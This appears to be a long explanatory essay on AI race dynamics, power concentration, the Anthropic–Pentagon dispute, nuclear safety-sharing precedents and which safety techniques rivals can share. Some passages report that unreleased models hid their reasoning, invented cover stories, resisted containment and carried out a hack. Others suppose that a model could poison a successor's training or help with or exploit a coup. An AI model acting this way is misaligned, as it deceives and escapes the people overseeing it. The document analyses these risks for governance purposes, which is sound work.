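Another reply is that a human takeover could lead to an AI takeover. People who use AI to stage a coup must trust it to seize power, and they can't easily have other people monitor it, because those people might object to the coup. If the AI has aims of its own, the coup is an ideal opportunity to pursue them. If it instead hands the country over to the plotters, alignment has worked, but it has helped a coup succeed.

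The enmity scale shows how much this argument should count against alignment research. Suppose an outsider has an enmity of 1.5 towards one tyrant, whom they consider worse than an AI disaster, and 0.3 towards every other possible winner. If the AI obeys, the outsider gets −0.5 when the tyrant wins and 0.7 when someone else does. If it does not obey, there is a disaster and the outsider gets 0. Making AI more obedient is therefore good for the outsider unless the tyrant is more than 58% likely to win.

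Someone can believe that the worst human takeovers would be worse than extinction and still want researchers to solve alignment, assuming that better alignment doesn't change who wins. If obedient AI lets a tyrant win, the case for alignment research is weaker, and preventing coups becomes more urgent as alignment improves.

### Safety measures that move power

A licensing scheme that lets only approved companies train the most capable models would leave fewer teams in the race, which usually makes the race safer. It would also protect those companies from new competitors and give the officials who approve them a great deal of power.

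The US government already has some influence over who can use the strongest models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives wanted fixed rules instead of case-by-case decisions, because officials could choose the winners before anyone knew the rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained of "a moving target". Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned that companies might game any benchmark that the rules relied on. Letting officials decide case by case allows them to respond to such gaming, but also to reward their friends.

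Restrictions on chips shift power between countries, and their supporters often say that this is the goal. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026) that Anthropic had advocated strong export controls on chips "to ensure a democratic advantage". The same controls might reduce the shared risk if the United States used its longer lead to develop AI more carefully. But a chip shortage looks the same to China whether the United States wants time for safety or wants to win, so China has no reason to treat the controls as a favour. It may respond by hurrying, or by refusing to cooperate on anything else.

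Centralisation involves the sharpest trade-off. In the 2013 race model, a single team has no reason to skimp on safety, so merging all the teams into one would remove the danger entirely. But the model does not cover what that team does after it succeeds. Whoever controlled a single project would have exclusive access to its AI from the start, and no rival would have comparable AI to expose or resist a coup.

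Hadshar is sceptical of a new Manhattan Project for this reason, and generally worried about international bodies that would put all AI development in one institution. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer something like Intelsat, which countries set up to run communications satellites together. An international body would oversee AI development but contract it out to several competing developers. This would keep some checks on power, but also some of the pressure to hurry.

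Hadshar warns that even a measure aimed directly at power grabs might only shift the opportunity to someone else if it is as narrow as auditing models for secret loyalties. If audits stop a company's chief executive from subverting the army's AI, a president who openly commands that AI has one fewer rival.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the companies

In November 2026, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* reported on a debate among staff at the two companies. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. A third option was to keep training new models but use the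 strongest only inside the companies.

If a company keeps a model internal, terrorists can't ask it for help with a virus, and foreign companies can't train their own models on its answers. But this does much less to prevent loss of control. Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility covered how it used its own models.

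Companies also use the models they don't release. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data but had no plans to release. The model shows that the public could not judge Anthropic's capabilities from the models it sold. It was not evidence of a huge secret lead, because Anthropic said that it routinely trained exploratory models of this kind, and the improvement over its previous model was smaller than the last big jump.

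In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants to close this gap by law. Amodei had proposed a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a new model to help build a better one. Patel would require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way. He argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public has even less reason to trust it with building its successor. Inside a data centre, a misaligned model could poison the next model's training data, or leave it a way out of the closed environment where researchers test it.

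Patel expects the gap to widen if nobody intervenes. To release a model, a company has to build filters, satisfy its lawyers and train the model for tasks like designing slides, none of which helps the company build better AI. A company trying to reach superintelligence first will resent the delay. If each new release also threatens more jobs, the company may stay quiet to avoid public anger. And as research speeds up, companies will make more undisclosed progress in the same number of months.

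Patel goes too far in claiming that making a model safe for the public is only part of making it safe to build its successor. A model might be completely loyal to its makers and still fall for a stranger's trick questions about viruses. The company's own researchers aren't asking those questions, so that model is safer when only they use it. Patel's argument works much better for a model that deceives the people watching it. Mills's sources feared this kind of deception, and said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for it.

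Concern about power is also a strong reason for release, because a company can't have exclusive access to a model that everyone can use. But Patel thinks it might be sensible for the public version to refuse to do advanced AI research, so that America's adversaries couldn't use it to build their own successors. The companies would then still have the most valuable capability to themselves after the waiting period. Patel's rule would show outsiders how capable the models were without giving them the same power.

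OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If the company keeps using its newest models internally at the same pace, slower releases will protect the public from misuse but widen the gap that worries Patel. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. A company's releases make that fear hard to confirm or rule out, because selling a model earns money now, while holding it back to build a better one could earn more later.

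### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about who may limit what a model does. Anthropic let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for most purposes, but its contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built safeguards against these uses into Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused.

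Amodei opposed mass surveillance because it would give the government too much power over citizens. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI isn't reliable enough, and said they might eventually prove critical to national defence. So the first objection was mostly about power concentration and the second mostly about safety, although he also feared that AI weapons would lack the judgement of professional troops.

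Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in a post quoted by DW that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto over military operations. But restricting the military to "lawful" uses is a weak limit when the law is out of date. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

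The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company from defence contracts as a security threat. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported critics' view that the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. A contest between companies can weaken safeguards against power concentration as well as accidents, because one company's refusal achieves little if the customer can turn to a competitor.

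Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California blocked one version of the designation, which had barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The judge called the government's evidence "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second version, issued under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

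The judges' questions at the hearing in May show how the two problems had become mixed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." She and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the company, was enough reason to see a risk. People who fear loss of control also worry that AI is unpredictable, and usually conclude that its makers should build in more limits. Here the same worry helped the government exclude a company that had insisted on limits.

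Anthropic and the Pentagon each had good reason to distrust the other's position. If a model may refuse an army's orders because of its maker's views, someone outside the army partly controls it. This differs from a secret loyalty because Anthropic declared its limits openly and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Still, few people would want the chief executives of AI companies to decide what a democratic country's army may do. But a model that carries out every lawful order removes one of the protections against a coup, the chance that a soldier or official will refuse.

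In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. Even if Anthropic wins, the courts will have decided only whether the Pentagon may punish a company for its limits, and Congress will still have to decide whether there should be limits on the military use of AI, whoever supplies it.

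### Do safety advocates seek power?

Some people would say Anthropic should have expected what happened to it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that the AI safety community was "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tended to do things that greatly increased its power. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, shaping the values of AI systems, giving jobs and grants to people who worry about AI, and keeping research and model weights private. Ngo did not accuse anyone of selfishness, and he accepted that nobody gets much done without some power. But he thought this community sought more power than most advocacy groups do, partly because its members felt the problem was urgent and nobody else would act in time.

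Outsiders can't see people's motives, and selfish people also claim to have good ones, so it is sensible for outsiders to look at who would gain power. Ngo thought this explained much of the hostility towards the AI safety community. People criticised companies for not releasing models, objected to billionaires' funding of the field, asked whose values AI would have, and formed a movement in favour of open-source AI. He expected power struggles over AI to get worse as more people realised how much power it would bring, and as the people best at winning such struggles joined in. In 2026, critics charged that Amodei's plan to slow AI down would concentrate power in Anthropic, which is the kind of reaction Ngo predicted.

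Ngo proposed two remedies, legitimacy and competence. Legitimacy means informing the public and building mechanisms that stop anyone, including safety advocates, from gaining too much power. Competence matters because more people will worry about AI without any prompting as it becomes more capable, so decision-makers' ability to respond sensibly under stress is more important than whether they are worried now. Ngo also advised people to stop thinking it was their job to ensure a good outcome, because anyone who thinks so will try to control others, provoke a backlash, and then want still more control.

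One person who replied to Ngo suggested that safety advocates should get better at winning power struggles. He admitted this would be uncooperative but thought it worth doing to some degree. If ruthless people are about to join the struggle, as Ngo expects, advocates who step back may only leave more room for them. Ngo would presumably answer that advocates who fight for control will be beaten by people with more practice, and will have lost the public's trust by then.

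Whether more competent leaders help depends on when they see the danger, because until then they will race more effectively than incompetent ones. The events of 2026 give Ngo some support, since the Hugging Face attack led several executives to call for restraint, and even Trump softened a little between September and November. But by November the companies' staff were saying that they could not control their newest models, so AI was improving faster than worry about it was spreading.

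The Pentagon dispute shows a difficulty with legitimacy. An elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide how its army uses AI, and it may use that claim to demand fewer safeguards. Ngo's advice works best for measures that limit everyone's power, including the power of those who propose them. A company is easier to believe when it asks for outside inspectors in its own laboratories than when it asks for restrictions on its competitors' chips, though Anthropic has asked for both.

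## What nuclear rivals did and did not share about safety

The United States has had to decide several times whether to help a rival keep its nuclear weapons safe. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States wanted the Soviet Union to keep tight control of its arsenal even while the two countries prepared to fight each other.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied four such decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using archives and 20 interviews. The United States shared safety technology in two cases and withheld it in the other two. Ding argues that wanting to help was not enough, and that the nature of the technology explains much of the difference.

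### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Without one, the people who physically hold a weapon may be able to use it on their own authority. This worried President Kennedy's advisers because the United States kept many of its weapons in Europe, some on allies' aircraft. In June 1962, the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) set out a crash programme to fit locks to those weapons.

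The first locks were simple. A government document in The President and the Bomb, an online archive, describes the lock for the Pershing missile's warhead as an electro-mechanical switch with a single four-digit code. A foreign engineer who heard that description could design something similar without seeing an American weapon.

The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* explains that modern locks are part of the warhead's design. They allow only a few wrong guesses and are difficult, though not impossible, for a thief to bypass, which gives the owner time to recover a stolen weapon. To add such a lock, engineers must know which parts of the warhead a thief might rewire and how to put the lock out of reach.

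An environmental sensing device is a switch that guards mainly against accidents. It keeps the firing circuit open until the weapon has been through the physical conditions of real use. In a missile warhead, the switch might close only after the long acceleration of a launch, which a fall from a lorry or a fire in a storeroom would not reproduce. Engineers have to match the switch to a particular missile's flight, so anyone who helps another country with the switch may learn how that country's missiles perform.

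### Four decisions

Ding compares the cases by how complex the technique was and how much the two countries' experts had worked together beforehand.

| Recipient | Years | Technical complexity | Prior technical cooperation | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Low | Weak | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | High | Weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | High | Weak | Withheld |
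| Russia | 1994–2007 | High | Strong | Shared |

The Soviet case coincided with the worst years of the Cold War. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new locks in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. American and Soviet weapons scientists had hardly worked together, but the Soviets only had to learn that such a lock was possible and that the Americans thought it worth having.

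Russia received more complex help after the Soviet Union collapsed. A programme between American and Russian weapons laboratories began in 1992, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Hecker, who then directed the Los Alamos laboratory, believed in starting with basic science so that people could build trust before discussing anything sensitive. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security.

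Relations with China's weapons scientists began similarly. Visitors from Los Alamos toured China's nuclear test site in 1990, and a Chinese delegation visited the three American weapons laboratories in February 1994. When Hecker went to Beijing the following month, a vice president of the Chinese weapons laboratory told him, "we are writing a paper together, and today we finished the introduction". The exchanges never reached the subject of weapon locks.

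Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to give Pakistan permissive action links and decided against it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). The United States was still worried enough to spend about $100 million on training and equipment for Pakistan's nuclear security by 2010, as *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* reports.

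### Why a good motive was not enough

The United States had a motive to share safety knowledge with China too. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had designed its weapons to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, so an accident that set off a warhead's ordinary explosive at a single point could cause a significant nuclear explosion. China also did not seem to be using insensitive explosives, which are hard to set off by accident.

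Fixing problems like these takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has spent years putting locks into warheads knows which designs looked sound on paper but failed in testing. People usually pass on this knowledge by working together on the actual problem, though a speech may be enough to explain something as simple as a four-digit switch.

The problem arises when cooperation involves the inside of a nuclear weapon. If American engineers had worked on a Pakistani warhead, they might have learned how to disable it. The Pakistanis would have learned how Americans protect their own warheads, and perhaps how to defeat that protection. Each side had to worry about what it would reveal, even if it trusted the other's motives.

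The recipient also had to worry about sabotage. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports a suspicion in Pakistan that American technology in its warheads could contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn the weapons off. If the technology was a simple switch, Pakistan could have taken it apart to check it, or built its own. A complicated device deep inside the warhead would have been much harder to check, and the Americans could not easily have proved it harmless without explaining exactly how it worked.

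Earlier cooperation helps because scientists who know each other have a better sense of what they can discuss without giving away secrets. They also have some evidence about whether the other side uses what it learns to cause harm. Ding therefore expects strong ties to matter for a complex technique and hardly at all for a simple one.

China eventually made some of the improvements on its own. According to a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosives in a nuclear test in July 1996. But China's tests in the 1990s also helped it design smaller, lighter warheads, which a country needs to put several on one missile. An American helping with that work would have found it hard to make Chinese weapons safer without also making them more capable.

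### Objections to sharing

Some people opposed sharing because they thought that safer weapons would be more dangerous in practice. A country without good locks can protect its weapons by keeping them in pieces, or by storing the warheads away from the missiles. Once it has locks, it may feel able to assemble the weapons and hand them to its troops. (AI developers could respond to better safeguards in the same way.)

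This could cancel out the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country keeps 5 weapons ready to use, and each has a 1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands and being usable. If locks cut that chance to 0.1% but the country now keeps 50 weapons ready, the expected number of such incidents stays the same. The country could also use its weapons faster in a crisis. The objection is much weaker for a country that already keeps its weapons ready, as the Soviet Union and the United States did, because locks would reduce the danger without changing much else.

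Sharing could also look like approval of the weapons program. If the United States helped Pakistan soon after its first tests, other governments might conclude that a country that built a bomb despite international opposition would eventually get help securing it. A refusal would avoid sending that message but leave Pakistan's weapons less secure. By 2001 Pakistan already had the bomb, so a refusal could only discourage other countries from building one.

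Helping a rival's weapons scientists could look like betrayal to people at home, and that impression could end cooperation. The Cox Report, which came out of a congressional investigation in 1998 and 1999, accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads, and the press treated Los Alamos as the scene of the theft. The two countries' weapons laboratories then stopped cooperating, although their programme had dealt with securing nuclear material, not warhead design. According to Hecker, the report also humiliated the Chinese scientists, because their own public came to believe that their achievements were copied.

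### Technology or politics?

The Cox Report suggests a simpler explanation for the Chinese case: American politics would have prevented sharing regardless of the technology. Hecker supplies considerable evidence for this. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese test site and brought home a request for help with permissive action links. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. The treaty forbids helping countries outside a group of five to make nuclear weapons, but China is one of the five because it tested a bomb before 1967. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

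In 1994, Hecker's Chinese hosts said they were particularly interested in working on weapons safety, and he recommended such work to Washington, but the State Department confined the programme to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. Much of the government worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to Pakistan's and North Korea's weapons programmes. Every contact now needed clearance from several agencies, so Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

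Ding treats weak cooperation as a reason the United States could not share complex technology, but the government had itself kept the cooperation weak. If the same distrust both prevented the scientists from working together and ruled out sharing the locks, the weak cooperation might not have caused the refusal.

Attempts to revive the programme after 2003 failed for reasons even less related to technology. The Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, persuaded the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration would put both in writing.

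American officials also secretly helped France with its nuclear weapons from the 1970s, as Richard Ullman revealed in *The Covert French Connection* (1989). French scientists described their plans, and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. France was an ally, so the case is weak evidence about whether rivals will cooperate, but it suggests that Washington could get around a legal obstacle to sharing knowledge when it wanted to.

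Ding's explanation still accounts for cases that the political one does not. In 1962 American officials told the Soviet Union about the locks even though American politics was hostile to it. Distrust alone also does not explain why the United States later refused Pakistan locks but gave it training and equipment. American laboratories resumed work with China's civilian nuclear institutes after the Cox Report, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they helped improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. Guards, fences and accounting systems sit outside the weapon, so the Americans could help with them without seeing its design. Officials may also have found this help easier to defend in public, but that is partly because it revealed so little.

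The two explanations therefore overlap. A fear of spies matters more when there is more to steal, so a complex technique needs more political trust than a simple one. It is harder to say how much of that trust has to come from scientists working together. Of the four cases, the United States shared a complex technique only with Russia, which differed from China and Pakistan in other ways. The collapse of the Soviet Union had made the danger of stolen weapons unusually urgent. Russia was also America's equal in nuclear experience, with 715 tests to China's 45 or so, so the Americans could expect to learn something in return.

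All four decisions were also American, and another country might have behaved differently. The 1994 Los Alamos paper raised the possibility that Russia had already helped China with permissive action links. If so, Russia shared a complex technique soon after the two countries' weapons institutes resumed contact after about three decades. That would suggest that a couple of years of cooperation can be enough for such sharing. But Hecker's later review of Russian sources found little mention of work with China on nuclear safety or security.

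Rivals can break off contacts more easily than they can rebuild them. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has derailed official cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met unofficially in July 2026, at a training centre near Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

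### What an AI technique would have to be like

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses permissive action links as a precedent for AI. It argues that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own sake, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. It also warns against helping China build more capable AI, and says that procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents may be safer to share than technical methods.

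An AI technique would resemble the locks of 1962 if its owner could explain it without showing anyone the model it protects. One example is a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights. A method that works only after engineers have spent months adjusting it to one model would be more like a modern warhead lock, and rivals would probably need to have worked together before they could share it. The need for earlier cooperation may be less of an obstacle than it was with nuclear weapons, because AI researchers publish much of their work and often know their foreign colleagues.

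The technique would also have to improve control without adding much power. A lock does not increase the force of a nuclear explosion, although it may make a government more willing to deploy the weapon. Better intent alignment might not meet this condition, because it would also make the recipient's AI more useful for attacking the country that supplied the technique. The recipient would want to rebuild the technique from a description or inspect every line of code. It could not check a rival's trained model this way, because nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behavior that serves the rival.

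Finally, rivals can share a safety technique only if somebody has one that works. The Americans could tell the Soviets about permissive action links, the locks on their nuclear weapons, because the locks worked. AI companies' own staff doubt that they can contain their strongest models. Those models can also act to get around their controls, a problem the designers of the nuclear locks did not face.

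## Which AI safety techniques can rivals share?

If an AI company discovered a reliable way to keep powerful AI under control, it would seem to have a selfish reason to share the technique with a rival, since a disaster at the rival's laboratory would hurt the company too. The rival would seem to have a strong incentive to accept. Yet companies and governments closely guard some of their safety knowledge, sometimes with good reason. A safety technique can also help a rival win, and teaching it may mean revealing other information.

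### What a partner could gain

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four dangers of working on safety with a rival country.

Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere. A government that thinks AI is already advancing too fast might regret this even if no country gained on its rivals.

It could also help one rival in particular. This worries the leading country most, because a less advanced partner learns from the leader's people and equipment as well as from published results.

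Safety work can expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's power grid, researchers have to know how the grid works and where it is weak. If a rival's researchers join the project, they will learn this too.

A partner could also use the cooperation to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software both countries come to rely on.

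Scientists cooperate a great deal anyway. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author. It can be hard for one country to keep research results to itself. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research lab in China introduced residual networks, a way of building much deeper neural networks, and developers in both countries benefited.

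### Four kinds of safety work

Bucknall and colleagues then estimate how serious each danger would be in four areas where governments or researchers have proposed cooperation. Verification means checking another party's claims about its AI systems or computing resources without relying on its word. Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Infrastructure covers shared computers and research software. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do.

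| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

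Protocols are the best techniques to share because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Two governments can agree on what counts as an "AI incident" without showing each other any code. The main risk is that one of them will push for rules that favor its own companies, as governments and companies have done with other technical standards. That is a dispute over how to divide the benefits of common rules.

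Verification methods are nearly as suitable for sharing. A method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model doesn't improve the model. Rivals can also agree beforehand on how much an inspection will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors that could not capture more than an agreed level of detail.

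The remaining dangers come from developing the tools. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to design a check for it, and an inspector counting chips will also see how the owner secures the site. A partner might plant a flaw in a tool that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

Sharing infrastructure is risky because it has many uses. A computer cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model. But sharing the cluster gives each partner a better chance of noticing what the other is doing with it, which makes a large secret advantage less likely.

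Evaluation overlaps with capability research because testers have to get a model's best performance out of it to find the worst it could do, and their methods may work for everybody. Researchers found, for example, that simply telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Evaluators use this technique, and some developers have since built it into their products. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons is also risky to share, because specialists have to put sensitive knowledge into it and a weapons programme could use the scores to measure its progress. A test of whether a model repeats falsehoods is much less risky.

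Rivals can choose to cooperate on the safer parts of each area. Companies could agree on common standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own defences secret. They could also work together on ways to test the systems that monitor AI agents. Bucknall and colleagues think this would avoid most of the risks of testing the models themselves.

The ranking compares only the dangers of cooperation, not the benefits. It also leaves out the training methods that would give a model the goal of doing what its operator asks. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new. They can require a company to fix a deceptive model, but they don't explain how. A country that shared only the safest items in the table would help its rival notice and report danger, but the rival would still have to work out how to fix the problem.

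### When a safety technique is also a better product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why the training methods are harder to share. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. If people consistently choose a polite refusal over a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse such requests.

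But people also prefer answers that are clear, correct and relevant, so the same process makes a model much more useful to customers. This is a capability externality, which is when a safety technique also makes AI more capable or easier to deploy. The method also works regardless of whose wishes it serves. RAND points out that a developer could use it to make a model favour freedom and equality or repeat Chinese Communist Party ideology.

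An example with invented numbers shows how much a company could improve its rival's chance of winning and still gain from sharing a technique. Two companies are equally likely to win a race, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. One of them has a technique that cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. With an enmity of 0.5 towards its rival, that company has an expected payoff of 0.65 if it keeps the technique to itself and 0.675 if it shares it, assuming sharing doesn't change the odds of winning. If sharing raises the rival's chance of winning above about 56%, the company does better to keep the technique. At an enmity of 0.2, it should share as long as the rival's chance stays below about 72%. Friendlier rivals can therefore share techniques that more hostile ones can't, even when they agree completely about the danger.

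The side effects of a safety technique sometimes appear only later. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of a model, mainly to find out whether it is safe. RAND notes that in a few cases their discoveries have inspired designs that need less computing power but are no safer. Those designs are especially valuable to Chinese developers, because American export controls limit the chips they can buy. A set of problems that tests how well a model can hack could also help train it to hack.

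### RAND's more cautious advice

These side effects explain why RAND, advising the United States in January 2025, favoured cooperating with China on risk-management protocols and incident reporting over sharing technical methods. The two governments could also discuss "red lines", the capabilities or behaviours that should cause alarm, or exchange experience of running a safety institute. American officials might learn about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while the United States was still debating how to do it.

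RAND and Bucknall and colleagues agree about protocols. They differ mainly over verification, which is technical work but appears in the table as fairly safe. Bucknall and colleagues have the better case, because the safety of sharing depends on what a particular project would reveal, and a method for checking a claim may reveal less than a frank conversation about how a company manages its risks. RAND's rule is easier for officials to apply, though, because they don't have to judge in advance whether research will have side effects.

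Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques anyway, so secrecy might only delay them. RAND accepts much of this objection, but replies that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. But if a few months matter that much, it also matters whether China spends them running powerful AI without a safeguard that Americans already have.

RAND also warns that someone with better seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. If AI became more reliable, China might put it in charge of weapons sooner, while it was still too unreliable. RAND admits that some non-technical cooperation could have this effect too.

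### How a rival can use up the extra safety

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. With seatbelts and cycle helmets, it usually cancels only part of the benefit. AI developers have a stronger reason than most drivers to speed up, because they are competing with each other.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring this problem. In its model, a company can make its AI perform better by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough lets the company get the same performance with less risk, or better performance with the same risk. Modeling Cooperation, the research group that built the tool with Trager, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can push companies to take the whole benefit as performance. The AI they released would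 then be as risky as before, even though everyone knew how to make it safer.

A simplified version, again with invented numbers, shows how. Companies A and B each have an enmity of 0.5, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined speed, so a company going twice as fast as its rival wins two times in three. Each unit of a company's speed adds one percentage point to the chance that its AI will cause a disaster if the company wins. Company A then invents a technique that halves the chance of disaster at any given speed.

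| Speed limit | Who has the technique | A's speed | B's speed | Chance of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither | 20 | 20 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| None | Only A | 34 | 22 | 19% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| None | Both | 40 | 40 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 15 | Neither | 15 | 15 | 15% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 15 | Only A | 15 | 15 | 11% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 15 | Both | 15 | 15 | 7.5% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

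If there is no speed limit and A has kept the technique to itself, sharing it immediately cuts the danger from B's AI from 22% to 11%. But going faster is now less dangerous for B, so B speeds up from 22 to 40, and A speeds up from 34 to 40 to keep pace. The chance of disaster ends up at 20%, slightly higher than before A shared the technique, and A has lost its lead.

The companies behave this way because they stop accelerating only when the extra danger outweighs the better odds of winning. If both have the same technology and nothing limits their speed, they stop when the chance of disaster reaches e/(2 + e), where e is their enmity, however good the technology is. That chance is 20% at an enmity of 0.5 but would be about 9% at 0.2, so reducing hostility would make disaster less likely, which the technique could not do.

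With a speed limit of 15, both companies would like to go faster but can't, so B can only use the shared technique to become safer. Sharing lowers the chance of disaster from 11% to 7.5% and raises A's payoff from 0.68 to 0.69, which gives A a purely selfish reason to share.

Trager and colleagues call such a limit a performance boundary, the point beyond which better performance is too expensive to be practical. This implies, oddly, that safety techniques may help most when companies are reckless, because reckless companies are already going as fast as they can. Cautious companies still have room to speed up, so a small improvement in safety may achieve nothing, and only a large one will bring them to the boundary and start to reduce the danger.

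Modeling Cooperation adds some qualifications. A safety breakthrough can in theory leave the total danger higher than if nobody had made it, but this requires restrictive assumptions and is unlikely in practice. But if a safety technique helps researchers push the boundary itself outward, even reckless companies would use up some of the benefit. Lack of regulation makes the problem worse, as does the fact that other people bear much of the harm.

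It is unclear how closely real developers follow this logic. In the racing experiment described earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players took more risks when they fell behind. If developers also react mainly to their position in the race, a technique that makes everyone safer without changing who is ahead should cause less risk compensation than the model implies.

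*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies subsidies for competing developers and finds that it is often better to subsidise the one that worries less about disaster, because the more worried developer will not cut its own precautions as much in order to compete. A subsidy isn't a safety technique, but the result suggests that, even with risk compensation, the most careful rival may not always be the best one to help.

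### What competing companies share

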